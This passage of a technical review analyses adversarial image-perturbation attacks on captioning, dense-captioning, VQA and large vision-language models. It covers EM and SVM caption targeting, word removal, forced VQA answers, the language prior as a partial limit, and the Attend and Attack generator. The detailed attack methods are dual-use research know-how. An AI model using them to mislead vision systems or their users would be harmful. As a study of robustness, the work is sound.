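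The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the true probabilities of the free words given the fixed ones. It is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the quantity that the attacker wants to raise. The attack alternates between two steps, for at most 50 rounds:

- **E step.** Keep the image fixed and bring $q$ closer to the true probabilities, which tightens the bound.
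- **M step.** Keep $q$ fixed and change the image to raise the bound minus $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$. Here $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/c$ in Show-and-Fool, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller perturbation.

The method is "generalised" EM because the M step only has to improve the bound, using Adam, and doesn't have to find its maximum.

In the small case, the true probabilities given "dog" are 0.06/0.26 = 0.23 for "brown" and 0.77 for "small". But the published E step updates each gap using only the words before it, so it ignores "dog" and leaves $q$ at 0.6 and 0.4. The bound is then −1.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.26. This shortcut may even help the attack, because it puts a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.23 on making "dog" follow "brown", the word the decoder is about to write.

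The M step still contains a sum over all the ways to fill the gaps. Yan Xu and colleagues kept only the three most likely words for each gap, which cuts the number of combinations for $h$ gaps from $10{,}000^h$ to $3^h$. Gaps after the last fixed word don't matter, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. Memory on the graphics card was still limited, so for targets with only a few fixed words, they chose those words from the second to the seventh position. They also always fixed the first word (usually "a"), so at most five gaps come before the last fixed word, or 243 combinations.

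### Committing to one way to fill them

The second method adapts the structural support vector machine (SVM), a technique that makes one structured output, such as a sentence, outscore its rivals by a margin. The "latent" version allows for parts that nobody has specified. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2+\max_{\hat S}\big[\ln P(\hat S\mid x+\delta)+\Delta(S_F,\hat S_F)\big]-\max_{S_H}\ln P(S_F,S_H\mid x+\delta),$$

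where $\Delta$ is the number of words in the rival sentence $\hat S$ that differ from the target at the fixed positions. Each round has three steps:

1. Fill the gaps from left to right, each with the likeliest word given everything before it.
2. Build a rival sentence from left to right in the same way, with a bonus of 1 for each wrong word at a fixed position.
3. Change the image so that the filled-in target gains on the rival.

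In the small case, the first step chooses "brown". The formula requires the best complete path, "a small dog" at 0.20, but a search that doesn't look ahead returns the path with a value of 0.06. As with the E step, the attack works on the sentence that a greedy decoder would have begun.

The SVM method takes less computation than EM because it follows one target caption and one competing caption instead of weighing hundreds of combinations. Even on complete captions, it averaged 28 seconds per image on Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with 95 for EM.

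### Results on three models

Yan Xu and colleagues attacked three captioning models, Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell, and SCST. The last two use attention, and SCST is named after self-critical sequence training, the reinforcement learning method used to train it. For each model, they gave 1,000 images five target captions each, all generated by the same model for other images. From each complete caption they also made six partial ones, with one to three words free or with one to three words fixed in addition to the first. An attack succeeded if every fixed word appeared in its exact position. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with $\lambda$ at 0.1.

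| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell: EM | SVM | SCST: EM | SVM | Show-and-Tell: EM | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3 | 98.1 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| One word free | 91.5 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Two words free | 75.9 | 84.7 | 74.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Three words free | 56.0 | 75.3 | 51.8 | 76.0 | 34.1 | 39.8 |
| One word fixed | 89.1 | 85.0 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 46.1 | 28.7 |
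| Two words fixed | 86.2 | 73.1 | 63.7 | 70.7 | 42.5 | 21.2 |
| Three words fixed | 89.2 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 49.6 | 22.7 |

On the two attention models, success falls steadily as more words are left free, from above 99% to just over half with EM. Yan Xu and colleagues explain that each free word adds uncertainty that affects the fixed words after it. For example, in one failed attack, the target was "A … of people playing … game of soccer", but the model wrote "A small of people playing soccer in a field". It filled the second gap with "soccer" because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and after that, "game of soccer" was unlikely to follow.

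The decline reflects a weakness of the search and is weak evidence of how well the models resist, because every image that yields the complete caption also satisfies all the partial captions made from it. An attacker who wanted three free words on Show-Attend-and-Tell could target the complete caption and succeed 99.3% of the time instead of 56.0%. The success rate of the SVM method, which commits to one sentence in each round, also falls less than EM's as words become free. Partial targets are useful only when the attacker doesn't know a complete caption that the model can produce.

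When an attack forces only a few words into a caption, the model tends to take the rest from the real picture. Yan Xu and colleagues forced "cat" and "sitting" into the caption for a picture of a yellow train and got "A cat sitting in front of a train". The caption for a picture of a giraffe enclosure became "A man standing next to a giraffe standing next to a fence".

All of these rates depend heavily on $\lambda$. For complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, EM succeeded 99.3% of the time at $\lambda=0.1$, with an average $L_2$ norm of 4.28 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=1$ it succeeded 94.0% of the time with a norm of 1.69, and at $\lambda=10$ only 41.3% of the time with a norm of 0.75.

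### Why Show-and-Tell did better

EM almost never failed on the two attention models, but it failed on more than half of the complete captions for Show-and-Tell. The difference in encoders doesn't explain this gap. Show-and-Tell used Inception-v3 and the attention models used ResNet-101, but when Yan Xu and colleagues gave Show-and-Tell a ResNet-101 encoder too, EM's success rate dropped further, to 34.3%.

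They explain this by when image features enter the decoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST receive features at every word, so the gradient for each word flows directly back to the image. Show-and-Tell receives the image only once, at the start, so the gradient for its eighth word has to pass back through seven earlier LSTM steps and can weaken on the way. If this is right, later words should be harder to force on Show-and-Tell, and the success rate there does fall from the first positions to the seventh.

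That decline is weaker support than it seems. In a complete caption, one wrong word changes the input to all the words after it, so errors would accumulate towards the end even with perfect gradients. In a partial caption, a later fixed word usually has more free words before it. Measuring the same curve on the attention models would help separate these causes, but Yan Xu and colleagues plotted it only for Show-and-Tell.

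The gap also can't mean that Show-and-Tell is robust, because Show-and-Fool almost always succeeded against it. The architecture may well make the search harder at a given setting, but the attack succeeds with more effort.

### The rerun of Show-and-Fool

Yan Xu and colleagues also compared their methods with Show-and-Fool, on the trained copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had attacked. On 5,000 complete captions, EM succeeded 71.3% of the time, Show-and-Fool's margin loss 65.9% and the SVM method 50.0%. EM had reached only 44.0% on the other copy of the model, even though $\lambda$ was now 1, which penalises the perturbation more. Two trained copies of one architecture can evidently differ greatly in how easily an attack succeeds.

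There are several reasons not to read the rerun as a win for EM:

- The trade-off was the same for every method and every image, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable $c$ for each image and had far more success.
- The same trade-off doesn't mean the same thing for different losses. EM's perturbations were 35% larger on average (2.35 against 1.74), so it may simply have bought more success with more change to the image.
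- The margin in Show-and-Fool's loss was 10,000, the default in the released code, where Chen and colleagues' main experiments used 1. With so large a margin, the loss never levels off, and the attack goes on pushing words that already rank first.

The methods also differ less than their names suggest. A complete caption has no free words, so EM needs no E step and reduces to raising the log-probability of the target sentence while keeping the perturbation small. This is Show-and-Fool's other loss, which the rerun didn't include under its own name. When Chen and colleagues searched over $c$, their two losses did almost equally well. Yan Xu and colleagues concluded that the results don't settle which method is better.

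### Unusual sentences and ungrammatical ones

On Show-and-Tell, the failed attempts to force passive sentences and attributive clauses are weak evidence that the sentence type stopped the attack, because EM also failed on 56% of ordinary captions. On the other two models, the attack almost always succeeded with ordinary captions, so the sentence type probably caused the failures.

Yan Xu and colleagues also explain why untargeted attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell can produce ungrammatical captions, as theirs did. An image classifier that stops giving one label must give another, but a captioning model can move from a meaningful caption to any of the many meaningless strings close to it. They therefore saw no point in counting successful untargeted attacks.

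They also concluded that captioning models haven't learned grammar very well. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nothing in the objective rewards grammatical text and the perturbation may give the decoder features unlike any in its training. Partial-caption attacks can also produce ungrammatical text, since they force words into place whether or not the rest of the caption fits. One target, applied to a photograph of sheep, produced "A group of a variety of fruit and vegetables", which counted as a success. The models write grammatical captions for ordinary photographs, but the attacks show that they easily lose this ability on altered ones.

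### Removing a word

To hide an object, an attacker needs the reverse of a keyword attack, one that makes the model leave out one word and describe everything else as before. Chen and colleagues' released code includes an untargeted keyword mode, but they published no results for it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) includes a related proof of concept that aimed to change exactly one word of a caption, for example by recolouring the photograph. The experiment targeted a captioning model with a convolutional decoder.

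In *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) defined word removal as a separate task, which they named masked image captioning. They trained a generator to produce the perturbation, a method they called Show, Mask, and Tell. The training loss has three terms: one for removing the target word, one for keeping the caption accurate about the remaining content, and one for filtering the noise.

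The first two terms conflict. Neither number means much alone, because an attack could remove every target word by reducing every caption to "A picture", or keep every caption accurate by doing nothing. Ji and colleagues built a test set from MSCOCO and proposed a new measure, Attack Quality, but also reported the two results separately. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words while keeping 97.3% and 97.4% of the accuracy on the rest.

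*Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (Daw, Chung and colleagues, 2024) later tested how much the second term contributes, using a newer model, CLIP-Cap. The experiment used 50 MSCOCO photographs with two foreground objects each and tried to remove one object from each caption. An attack that only suppressed the target object removed it from 90% of the captions but kept the other object in 78%. Suppressing the target while reinforcing the other object raised these figures to 94% and 100%. Only reinforcing the other object still removed the target from 76% of the captions, perhaps because a short caption has little room for a second object.

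Removal can also go wrong when the model replaces the missing object with a new one. If "a man riding a horse" becomes "a man riding a cow", the horse is gone and the man is still there, but the caption is false. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that their two rates do not capture such additions or bad grammar.

In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) studied this problem in three large vision-language models, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. They argue that attacks which block information from an object's region leave a gap that the language model fills by guessing. In one example, such an attack hid a person near a park bench, and the new caption mentioned a fire hydrant that wasn't there. Their attack instead makes the features in the object's region resemble those of the background. On MSCOCO, it concealed 89% to 95% of the target objects and kept 77% to 82% of the others, while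 an earlier blocking attack concealed 80% to 88% and kept only 42% to 48%. Their attack still caused a substitution in a photograph of a coral reef, where a sea urchin replaced the hidden object in the caption.

Guesmi and Shafique also report that invented objects made up 18% to 23% of the objects in the new captions, compared with 52% to 58% for the earlier attack. However, in 23 of their 24 results on attacked images, the share of objects kept and the share invented add up to exactly 1, even though the two shares are defined using different counts and need not do so. The invention rates may therefore measure only how much of the original caption survived.

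## Making a model give a chosen answer or region description

Xiaojun Xu and colleagues tested whether localisation, attention or a modular structure protects a vision-language model against a targeted white-box attack. A dense captioning model locates regions of a picture before it describes them, a VQA model with attention weighs the regions before it answers, and a modular VQA model assembles a different network for each question. There was some reason to expect localisation to help, since Lu, Sibai and colleagues had recently found that adversarial examples made for image classifiers did not fool object detectors. But those examples had targeted only the classifiers, whereas Xu and colleagues gave the attacker access to the whole model, including the part that finds the regions.

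### Giving every region the same caption

DenseCap, the dense captioning model in these experiments, proposes 1,000 regions per image, ranks them by confidence, and describes each one with a CNN followed by an RNN. Its training loss has four terms for finding the regions and one for the captions.

The attack reuses this loss with false training data, pairing every true region $R_1, R_2, \dots$ of the source image with the target caption $C^t$. It then minimises the loss over the image's pixels, with the usual penalty on the size of the perturbation. The four region terms penalise any movement of the boxes, while the caption term pulls every description towards the target.

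In one altered image, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates but described each plate as "a window on a building". In another test, Xu and colleagues attacked one photograph with five different targets. For four of them, the top-ranked boxes still surrounded the same tree, which DenseCap described as "head of a person" in one version and "the water is calm" in another. The descriptions were wrong even when the boxes were correct because the captioning network works from the features inside each box, and the perturbation had changed those features.

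For the main test, Xu and colleagues picked five target captions at random from Visual Genome and attacked 1,000 images with each. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five top-ranked captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target. By that standard, 17 of the 5,000 attacks (0.34%) failed, all with the target "white clouds in blue sky".

The standard is very lenient. One attack aimed at "a window on a building" produced "a large white building" among its top five captions. The two phrases share only "a" and "building", but METEOR's original formula gives the pair a score of 0.20, so a caption like this could make an attack a success without mentioning a window. (In this case, the top-ranked caption matched the target exactly.)

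Success rates were much lower when measured by exact match. For each of the five targets, an average of more than 30% of the top-ranked captions were identical to the target. For three of the targets, the first caption was identical in more than half of the images. Show-and-Fool reached 95.8% on exact match against its own model.

The choice of targets probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues used sentences that their model had already generated, whereas people wrote the Visual Genome captions, some of which DenseCap may never produce word for word. For the target "a key on a keyboard", for example, DenseCap produced "a keyboard on a keyboard". Xu and colleagues also blame the difficulty of getting an RNN to produce an exact sentence and the randomness in DenseCap, whose results can vary between runs.

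A second test reversed the proportions, with 1,000 target captions and five images. By the lenient standard, 97.24% of these attacks succeeded (the paper's appendix reports 148 failures, which would make the rate 97.04%). In a third test, Xu and colleagues manually chose an irrelevant target for each of 100 images that DenseCap had described correctly, and only one attack failed.

All three tests gave every region the same target, so their success rates don't measure how often an attacker could relabel one object and leave the others unchanged.

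### Two ways to build a VQA model

For the VQA attacks, Xu and colleagues chose two models that scored about the same on the benchmark but had very different structures.

MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, uses the same network for every question. It is named after multimodal compact bilinear pooling, the method it uses to combine the image with the question. Bilinear pooling multiplies every image feature by every question feature, and the compact version approximates the result with far fewer numbers.

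N2NMN, an end-to-end neural module network, combines small reusable modules, such as ones that find or count objects. It predicts which modules to use and how to arrange them from the words of the question, so an attacker who changes only the image can't change that choice. The perturbation still affects what passes through the modules.

Both models use attention and choose from a fixed list of answers. They also take their image features from the same pre-trained CNN, which may be why many adversarial examples made for one also worked on the other.

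### A loss with three parts

The VQA attack minimises

$$\xi = -\log p_t + \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}(\hat a \neq t)\,\big(\log K + \log p_{\hat a}\big) + \lambda_2 \max(0,\; d - B + \epsilon).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target answer $t$, $\hat a$ is the answer the model currently gives, and $K$ is the number of possible answers, typically 3,000. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the model's answer differs from the target and 0 when it matches. The distance $d$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and $B$ is the bound on it.

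The first part rewards a higher probability for the target. The second part penalises the most likely answer, $\hat a$, when it is not the target, and the attack updates $\hat a$ at every step. The constant $\log K$ only keeps the second part from going negative, since the most likely of $K$ answers has a probability of at least $1/K$.

Xu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1. While the model's answer is wrong, the first two parts then add up to

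$$\log K + \log\frac{p_{\hat a}}{p_t},$$

which is the gap between two logits plus a constant. The attack is then using essentially the same margin loss that Carlini and Wagner found to work best on classifiers.

The two losses differ once the target becomes the most probable answer. Suppose it has a probability of 0.45 and the next answer has 0.40. A margin loss that only requires the target to rank first is now zero, so it no longer pushes the target's probability up. In the new attack, the second part of the loss is also zero, but the first part is still $-\log 0.45 = 0.80$ and falls to 0.05 if the target's probability rises to 0.95. The attack therefore continues to increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

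The third part limits the size of the perturbation. With $B=20$, $\epsilon=2$ and $\lambda_2=10$, it is zero until the root-mean-square change reaches 18 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, then rises by 10 per step. Below 18 steps its gradient is zero, so the attack doesn't reduce confidence to make the change smaller, as an attack with an ordinary size penalty would.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the image with the lowest loss always stays within the bound. At the bound, the third part alone adds 20 to the loss. For the unaltered photograph, the loss is at most $-\log p_t + \log K$, and $\log 3{,}000$ is about 8. If $-\log p_t$ is below 12, the original photograph has a lower loss than any image outside the bound, so the minimum must lie within it. With 3,000 answers, the proof therefore covers targets whose initial probability is above about six in a million.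 It applies only to the true minimum, which the optimiser may not find.

The attack starts from the photograph plus random noise and takes up to 1,000 steps with the Adam optimizer. After the first 50 steps, it stops as soon as the model gives the target answer. An attack that first succeeds at step 30 thus has about 20 more steps to raise the model's confidence in that answer. Xu and colleagues ran the attack from several starting points and kept the best result.

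The average distance was below 10 brightness steps, half the bound. This average is a poor guide to the smallest perturbation that would have worked, because the loss doesn't reward removing the random noise. Noise of up to 20 steps in either direction has a root-mean-square size of 11.5 if each pixel value gets its own random number. The reported average is lower, so the code may have drawn the noise differently. Xu and colleagues found the altered images hard to tell from the originals by eye.

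### What the new loss gained

Xu and colleagues ran four tests on the two models. The table gives the new attack's success rates, averaged over the source images.

| Targets | Attacks per model | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answers, chosen by hand | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs on 5 images | 30,000 | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 question-answer pairs on 5,000 images | 50,000 | 90% | 90% |
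| Answers of the wrong type | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

In the first test, both models had answered every question correctly on the original image. The target answer made sense for the question but was false for the image, which is what an attacker would usually want. The models gave the target a probability above 0.7 on almost every altered image.

The second test used 3,000 common question-answer pairs, made from the 1,000 most frequent questions in the training data and the three most frequent answers to each, and 3,000 rare pairs, made in the same way from the least frequent questions and answers. Xu and colleagues first dropped answers that appeared fewer than three times, because many were typing errors such as "kitten" for "kitchen". The questions often had nothing to do with the picture, but the models usually still gave reasonable answers.

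A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack did almost as well. It succeeded on 94.4% of these targets on MCB and 94.6% on N2NMN, which was 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points below the new loss. The difference was less than one point on each of the five images, and both attacks succeeded on all 100 hand-picked cases. The new attack's clear advantage was that it made the models assign much higher probabilities to the target answers.

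That advantage partly reflects how Xu and colleagues set up the comparison. The version in the comparison left out the confidence margin $\kappa$ of Carlini and Wagner's own attack and kept a size penalty with a fixed weight of 0.1, so it had no reason to go on raising the target's probability once the target was in the lead. (As printed, its formula also subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, which would make it zero for every image. Given the success rates, the code must have had them the right way round.)

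Xu and colleagues describe N2NMN as somewhat more robust than MCB, again based on the confidence, which was significantly lower on N2NMN. The success rates don't show this, since the attack did slightly better on N2NMN in the second test.

The modular design and the attention mechanism therefore gave little protection. In the examples Xu and colleagues inspected, the perturbation changed both the attention maps and the answer.

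### The question limits the answer

In the second test, the success rate hardly varied between the five images, ranging from 94.7% to 95.2% on MCB. The failures depended on the question and the target answer. To check this, Xu and colleagues attacked 5,000 images with each of ten question-answer pairs, five common and five rare.

On both models, nine of the ten pairs worked on every image and the tenth worked on none. MCB never answered "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in a room holding something in each hand, though that is a sensible reply, and N2NMN never answered "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" Each of these pairs worked on all 5,000 images against the other model, so neither answer is impossible for VQA models in general.

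A simplified model shows how this all-or-nothing pattern can arise. Suppose each answer's logit is the sum of a score from the question and a score from the image, and the attacker can set any image score between −4 and 4. For "What colour is the ball?", the question scores are 5 for "red", 4 for "blue" and −6 for "two". The attacker can make "blue" win by raising its logit to 8 and lowering that of "red" to 1. But "two" can reach −2 at most, while "red" can't fall below 1, so "two" never wins. The original photograph doesn't matter, because the perturbation can move the image scores anywhere in their range. MCB and N2NMN combine image and question in more complicated ways, but they too may have answers that no image features can make the highest-scoring for a given question.

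Xu and colleagues attribute the limit to the language prior. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) describes an extreme case. If the answer to "What color is the sky?" is always "blue" in the training data, a model can learn to answer from the question alone. An attacker then cannot change the answer by altering only the picture.

In their most direct test, Xu and colleagues took 100 questions of five types, beginning with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where", and gave each a target answer that belonged to another type. With five images per question, the attack succeeded in 39 of 500 attempts on MCB (7.8%) and 23 on N2NMN (4.6%). The Carlini-Wagner version succeeded in 6.8% and 3.8%. If success depends mainly on the question-answer pair, the five images add little independent evidence, and the difference between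 the two models may reflect just three or four questions.

Xu and colleagues also counted how often each model normally gives each answer. They asked "What sport is this?" about 5,000 validation images, many of which presumably showed no sport, then took one image and used each of the model's answers in turn as the target. The attack could produce every answer that the model had given at least once, and the more frequent answers tended to get higher probabilities. N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers than MCB, which often gave answers that suited the picture but not the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN has the stronger language prior and so offers an attacker fewer targets. However, they plotted only answers that had occurred at least once, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the others an attacker could reach.

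### Is the language prior a defence?

The prior stopped a white-box attacker with a generous bound more than nine times out of ten, which is better than most defences of the time. But the attacks it stopped were the ones that matter least, those whose target answers don't fit the question. A user who asks how many people are in a photo will know something is wrong if the answer is "brown", but could miss the error if it is "six" instead of "one". The attack always succeeded on the hand-picked targets, which were plausible answers of that second kind.

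A failed attack can also ruin the answer. Xu and colleagues tried to make MCB reply "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?" The prior kept the model from giving that answer, but its top five answers became "yes", "middle", "on wall", "left" and "background", none of which is an animal and each of which had a probability below 5%. The loss may have caused this, since it lowers the probability of whichever wrong answer ranks highest, then does the same to the next. Some other attacks counted as failures even though the model's answer meant almost the same as the target, such as "left" when the target was "to left".

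Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*, later tested the same limit on N2NMN and a newer model, the Memory, Attention and Composition (MAC) network. Their attack changed only background pixels, and they tested it on 1,000 image-question pairs from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. When the target answer belonged to the same category as the original, such as one number in place of another, the attack always succeeded on both models. When the target came from a different category, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time on N2NMN and 73.9% on the MAC network.

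The protection therefore varies greatly between models. N2NMN's design may help protect it, because the question alone selects the modules, and a module that counts is poorly suited to outputting a colour. The lower success rate could also reflect the attack's limits, since an attacker who could alter every pixel might succeed more often. CLEVR has only 28 possible answers, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for models that choose among thousands.

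*Supplementary material for “Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise”* includes cases, even on photographs, where an attack pushed the answer outside the question's category. Asked "How many people are in the photo?", N2NMN answered "1" for the original image, "6" when the attack's target was in the same category, and "brown" when the target was in a different one. When another question asked for a colour and the target was "cube", N2NMN answered "cylinder", which was the target's category but the wrong shape. In the thesis *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems*, Chaturvedi (2021) concludes that attackers can easily push VQA systems to answers in the same category or a different one, although this was easier with the MAC network than with N2NMN.

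Targets far in meaning from the original can be harder to reach even for image classifiers, which take no question. Xu and colleagues contrasted their result with earlier reports that targeted attacks on classifiers could always succeed, whatever the image and label. However, *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) found that labels close in meaning to the original were significantly easier to reach than distant ones, for every classifier tested. Part of what looks like a language prior may therefore come from how image features group similar things together. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the same 5,000 photographs always succeeded with some question-answer pairs and always failed with another.

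### The same limit in generative models

Large vision-language models write their answers freely instead of choosing from a list, and the limit seems much weaker for them. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model of this kind, with a perturbation of at most 16 brightness steps per pixel value, a bound no looser than the one Xu and colleagues used. Each altered image had to produce one fixed phrase in reply to many questions, and only an exact match counted.

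On questions about the particular image, the attack produced "metaphor" 99% of the time and "too late" 95%. It produced "not sure", a much more natural reply, least often, at 86%. Luo and colleagues concluded that success was unlikely to depend on the target's meaning or length. They compared only six phrases, but "metaphor" and "too late" had high success rates despite fitting almost no question about a photograph.

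The attack was less successful when Luo and colleagues optimised the image for a single prompt, producing "metaphor" on only 56% of these questions and "too late" on 38%. The more successful attack used ten prompts and repeatedly altered their internal representations to make the target answer less likely, so the image had to produce that answer under a wide range of wordings.

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further by pairing altered images with questions unrelated to the picture. Their attack still produced the target response 66% to 96% of the time on three models. Some of the targets, such as a refusal to help, would be plausible replies to almost any question, so this is weaker evidence about answers of the wrong type than the "metaphor" result. It does show that changing the question no longer reliably prevents the attacker's response.

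Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corrupted but Correct* that the language model's prior acts as an implicit, uneven defence. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model, describe 200 MSCOCO photographs as "A coconut." They classed 38 images as susceptible, 153 as resistant and nine as in between. After tracing the target through the model's layers, they concluded that the language decoder amplifies the false signal for susceptible images and suppresses it for resistant ones.

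There are several reasons to doubt this account. The study covers only one model and one target. It also classes images as resistant based on how badly the first stage of the attack did, and that stage optimised against the image encoder alone, so the grouping can't show that the decoder made the difference. Finally, after the word "A", "coconut" ranked 3,488th in the vocabulary for all 200 images, both clean and attacked. Arokiaraj and colleagues read this as a fixed property of the model, but it could equally mean that the measurement wasn't picking up the image at all.

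A low success rate can also reflect a weak attack. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL, with different targets and questions. Standard projected gradient descent produced the target response only 27% of the time, even on the question used to build the altered image, while their own attack succeeded 88% of the time on that question.

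## Using the model's attention map to place the perturbation

An attack that changes a VQA model's answer often changes its attention map as well. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues compared the maps before and after their attack on three photographs. In one, both MCB and N2NMN put most of their attention on a stop sign. After the attack, they attended to a street sign instead and predicted a one-way sign, probably because street signs and one-way signs are both long rectangular metal plates. In another, attention shifted from the rail tracks to windows that looked like those of a bus. The attack's loss had no attention term, so these shifts were a by-product of changing the answer.

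If attention moves when an attack succeeds, an attacker might also be able to use the attention map to choose which parts of a picture to change. Attend and Attack, a method from 2018, does this.

### Why the map moves

The model receives the weighted average $z=\sum_i \alpha_i a_i$ of the image features. Marking the attacked image's values with a prime, the change in this average splits exactly into two sums:

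$$z'-z=\sum_i(\alpha'_i-\alpha_i)\,a_i+\sum_i\alpha'_i\,(a'_i-a_i).$$

The first sum comes from attention moving to other places, and the second from features changing at the places that receive attention after the move. DenseCap's wrong descriptions inside correct boxes resemble the second case. An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha$, so a wrong answer accompanied by a shifted map doesn't prove that the shift caused the error.

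Softmax partly explains why the attention moves. Suppose a stop sign has an attention weight of 0.6, a street sign 0.3 and the rest of the picture 0.1. A perturbation lowers the stop sign's score until its weight is 0.2, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because the weights must sum to one, the other two now total 0.8, still in a ratio of three to one. The street sign's weight therefore rises to 0.6, the largest of the three, even though its score is the same as before.

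Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) derived this rule for current models in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* and checked it on attacks confined to the most-attended region. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.41, so the rule accounts for about 17% of the variation. When the perturbation fell on random regions, the redistribution had no clear pattern.

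Wu, Sang and colleagues found that successful attacks on image classifiers also shift and scatter the activation map (*Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*). But a moved map isn't a reliable sign of an attack, because ordinary image corruption slightly shifted or dispersed the heat maps of the VQA models in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024).

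### How Attend and Attack works

Sharma, Kalra and colleagues (2018), in *Attend and Attack*, trained a second network to turn a VQA model's attention-weighted features into a perturbation. They attacked Kazemi and Elqursh's Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer. The attack is white-box and untargeted, and has four steps:

1. The VQA model, with its weights frozen, takes a 448-by-448 crop of the photograph and the question, and computes its image features and attention weights as usual.
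2. The attack multiplies the features at each location by the attention weights. This gives a 14-by-14 grid with 4,096 numbers per location, presumably 2,048 for each of the model's two attention maps.
3. Four deconvolution layers, which enlarge a grid instead of shrinking it, bring it to full size. The first three double its width and height and the last multiplies them by four, so the side grows from 14 to 28, 56, 112 and finally 448. The last layer has three channels, one per colour.
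4. The attack adds the result to the photograph.

Only the deconvolution layers learn. Writing $N$ for their output, $h$ for the VQA model, $q$ for the question and $a^*$ for the correct answer, training minimises

$$\|N\|-\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x+N,q),\,a^*\big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty on perturbation size. The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so the second term rewards the generator for making that answer improbable. The gradient is backpropagated through the frozen VQA model to the generator's weights.

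Most of the computation goes into training the generator. After that, each image and question needs a single forward pass, whereas Xiaojun Xu and colleagues' attack takes up to 1,000 optimiser steps per image. The trained generator also doesn't need the correct answer, which the gradient-based baselines use.

The loss has no term for changing the attention map, which affects the perturbation only through the multiplication in the second step. Where the attention weight is close to zero, the generator's input is also close to zero regardless of what the image shows there, so the generator can tailor its output only to the regions the VQA model attends to. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a photograph of roses in a vase, the perturbation was concentrated on the attended region and changed the answer from "roses" to "sunflower".

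*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) describes a more direct attack on image classifiers, which suppresses the heat map for the correct class. The rationale is that heat maps look alike across networks, so an attack on them should transfer. These heat maps are computed after the classifier has run, to explain its output, whereas a VQA model uses its attention weights to produce its answer.

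### What it did to the answers

Sharma and colleagues compared their attack with FGSM, two iterative versions of it and a Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the VQA model's accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Yes/no | Number | Colour | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 41.2 | 61.1 |
| FGSM | 65.0 | 30.0 | 45.4 | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| I-FGSM | 60.0 | 24.3 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
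| MI-FGSM | 60.7 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 27.1 | 41.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65.1 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 48.9 |
| Attend and Attack | 37.0 | 30.9 | 12.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 |

The overall fall of 27.7 points is large. For comparison, a model that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the questions alone scored 48.8% on the same dataset. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the VQA model's accuracy to about that level, so they did roughly as much damage as hiding the image. Attend and Attack reduced it well below that level, which means its perturbations misled the model as well as removing information. On colour questions, the attacked model scored 12.8%, while a model in Agrawal and colleagues' tests scored 33% without an image.

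The advantage over I-FGSM comes from yes/no and colour questions. I-FGSM did more damage on counting and "other" questions. Yes/no questions make up 38% of the dataset, so the 23-point gap there outweighs the differences on other types. The generator may have specialised in yes/no questions because it learns from the whole training set, where they are the most common type. The attacked model answered only 37% of them correctly, which is worse than random guessing, so the perturbation often turned a correct "yes" or "no" into its opposite.

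Sharma and colleagues concluded that counting questions are much harder to attack. Their table only partly supports this, because I-FGSM lowered the counting score by 7.4 points, while Attend and Attack lowered it by only 0.8. The VQA model's counting accuracy may also have depended little on the image. Agrawal and colleagues found that image features didn't help their models with "how many" questions. A model without the image scored 43.8%, and one with it scored 40.3%. If most correct counts come from the wording of the question, an attack on the image can't remove them.

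### A row that doesn't add up

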